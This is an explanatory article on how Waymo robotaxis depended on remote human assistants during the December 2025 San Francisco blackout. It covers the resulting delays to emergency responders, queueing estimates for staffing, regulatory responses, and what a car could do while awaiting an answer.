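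On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the blackout caused a spike in requests, and the backlog delayed replies.

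The cars' perception was largely working during the blackout, so the event tested the human fallback almost in isolation. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable problems for the first few hours. Around 5 p.m., their requests for human help began to rise well above normal, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

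In those 11 hours, the cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes from which, by the commission's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. Waymo notes that some of these had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and says the cars resolved over 96% of the stops by driving on autonomously. That figure includes cars that drove on after a remote assistant finally replied, and it doesn't show how long they had blocked the road.

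*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of that time on hold, including most of one 53-minute call. The dispatchers could have had the cars moved, but they were waiting for Waymo, as were the cars. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, while the city documented at least four such incidents and considers its own count too low.

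Network trouble may have contributed. According to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, cars lost contact with Waymo when the cellular network failed, and 63 were reported stopped in intersections. Waymo's filing attributes the slow replies to the number of requests. The cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, an internet law center, notes that someone may have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

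Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Its staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that one human decision replaces hundreds of identical ones and cars there need to send fewer requests. But a car in a marked region may be more likely to mistake a red light hidden by glare for a dark signal.

### How many assistants a fleet needs

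The average number of assistants that a fleet keeps busy is

$$a = N \lambda s$$

where *N* is the number of cars, *λ* how often each car asks and *s* how long an answer takes. If 800 cars each ask once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, the requests add up to 24,000 seconds of work per hour, which keeps about 7 people busy. If a blackout makes each car ask every five minutes, the same fleet needs 80.

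Even on a normal day, 7 assistants are too few, because requests don't arrive evenly. If requests arrive at random and average 30 seconds but vary in length, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of almost 80 seconds with 7 assistants and less than 2 seconds with 10. A few extra assistants therefore greatly shorten waits in normal operation, but they don't help much when demand rises twelvefold.

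Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) states that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at a time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. At 30 seconds per request, they could answer each car once every 21 minutes. Suppose 35 of them were available to 800 cars in a blackout, and each car drove for five minutes after an answer before it needed help again. The 35 assistants would answer 70 requests a minute, so each car would get an answer every 11.4 minutes and spend about six of those minutes waiting.

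These request rates are invented, because none of the seven companies told the Senate office how often its cars request help. Waymo argues that the number of requests is a trade secret and a poor measure of how well its cars drive. But outsiders need that number to judge whether 70 people are enough. Dense fog could cause a similar spike and also worsen the pictures the assistants see.

California will penalize companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026). This gives companies a reason to answer the hotline, although half an hour is a long delay for an ambulance. *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that the state's motor vehicle department was also drafting rules for remote drivers.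 In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, calls for federal rules that ensure backup staff in a catastrophe.

The United States had no federal standard for remote assistance in March 2026. Senator Edward J. Markey's office (2026) announced a bill that would set requirements for assistants' location and qualifications, for network delay, and for reporting. San Francisco has asked California to require emergency plans that expand as fleets grow, and joint exercises to test those plans.

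### What the car does while it waits

More staff would shorten the wait but could not rule out a long one. The car therefore needs a safe state that doesn't depend on an answer. UN Regulation 157 specifies what a level 3 car must do when its driver doesn't respond. According to Waymo's filing, its cars at the dark signals waited until an assistant replied. Aurora states that a missing reply must not affect the safety of its trucks, which is closer to Regulation 157.

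What a car should do while waiting for a person's answer depends on the question. It should stay where it is if the question is whether a school bus is loading children. For a question about a dark traffic signal, it shouldn't wait in the intersection. It can send the question on the approach, allowing 120 m for a 10-second wait at 12 m/s, and pull over before the intersection if no answer has come.

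A car that asks because its perception is failing should start slowing down and moving toward a safe place when it sends the request.
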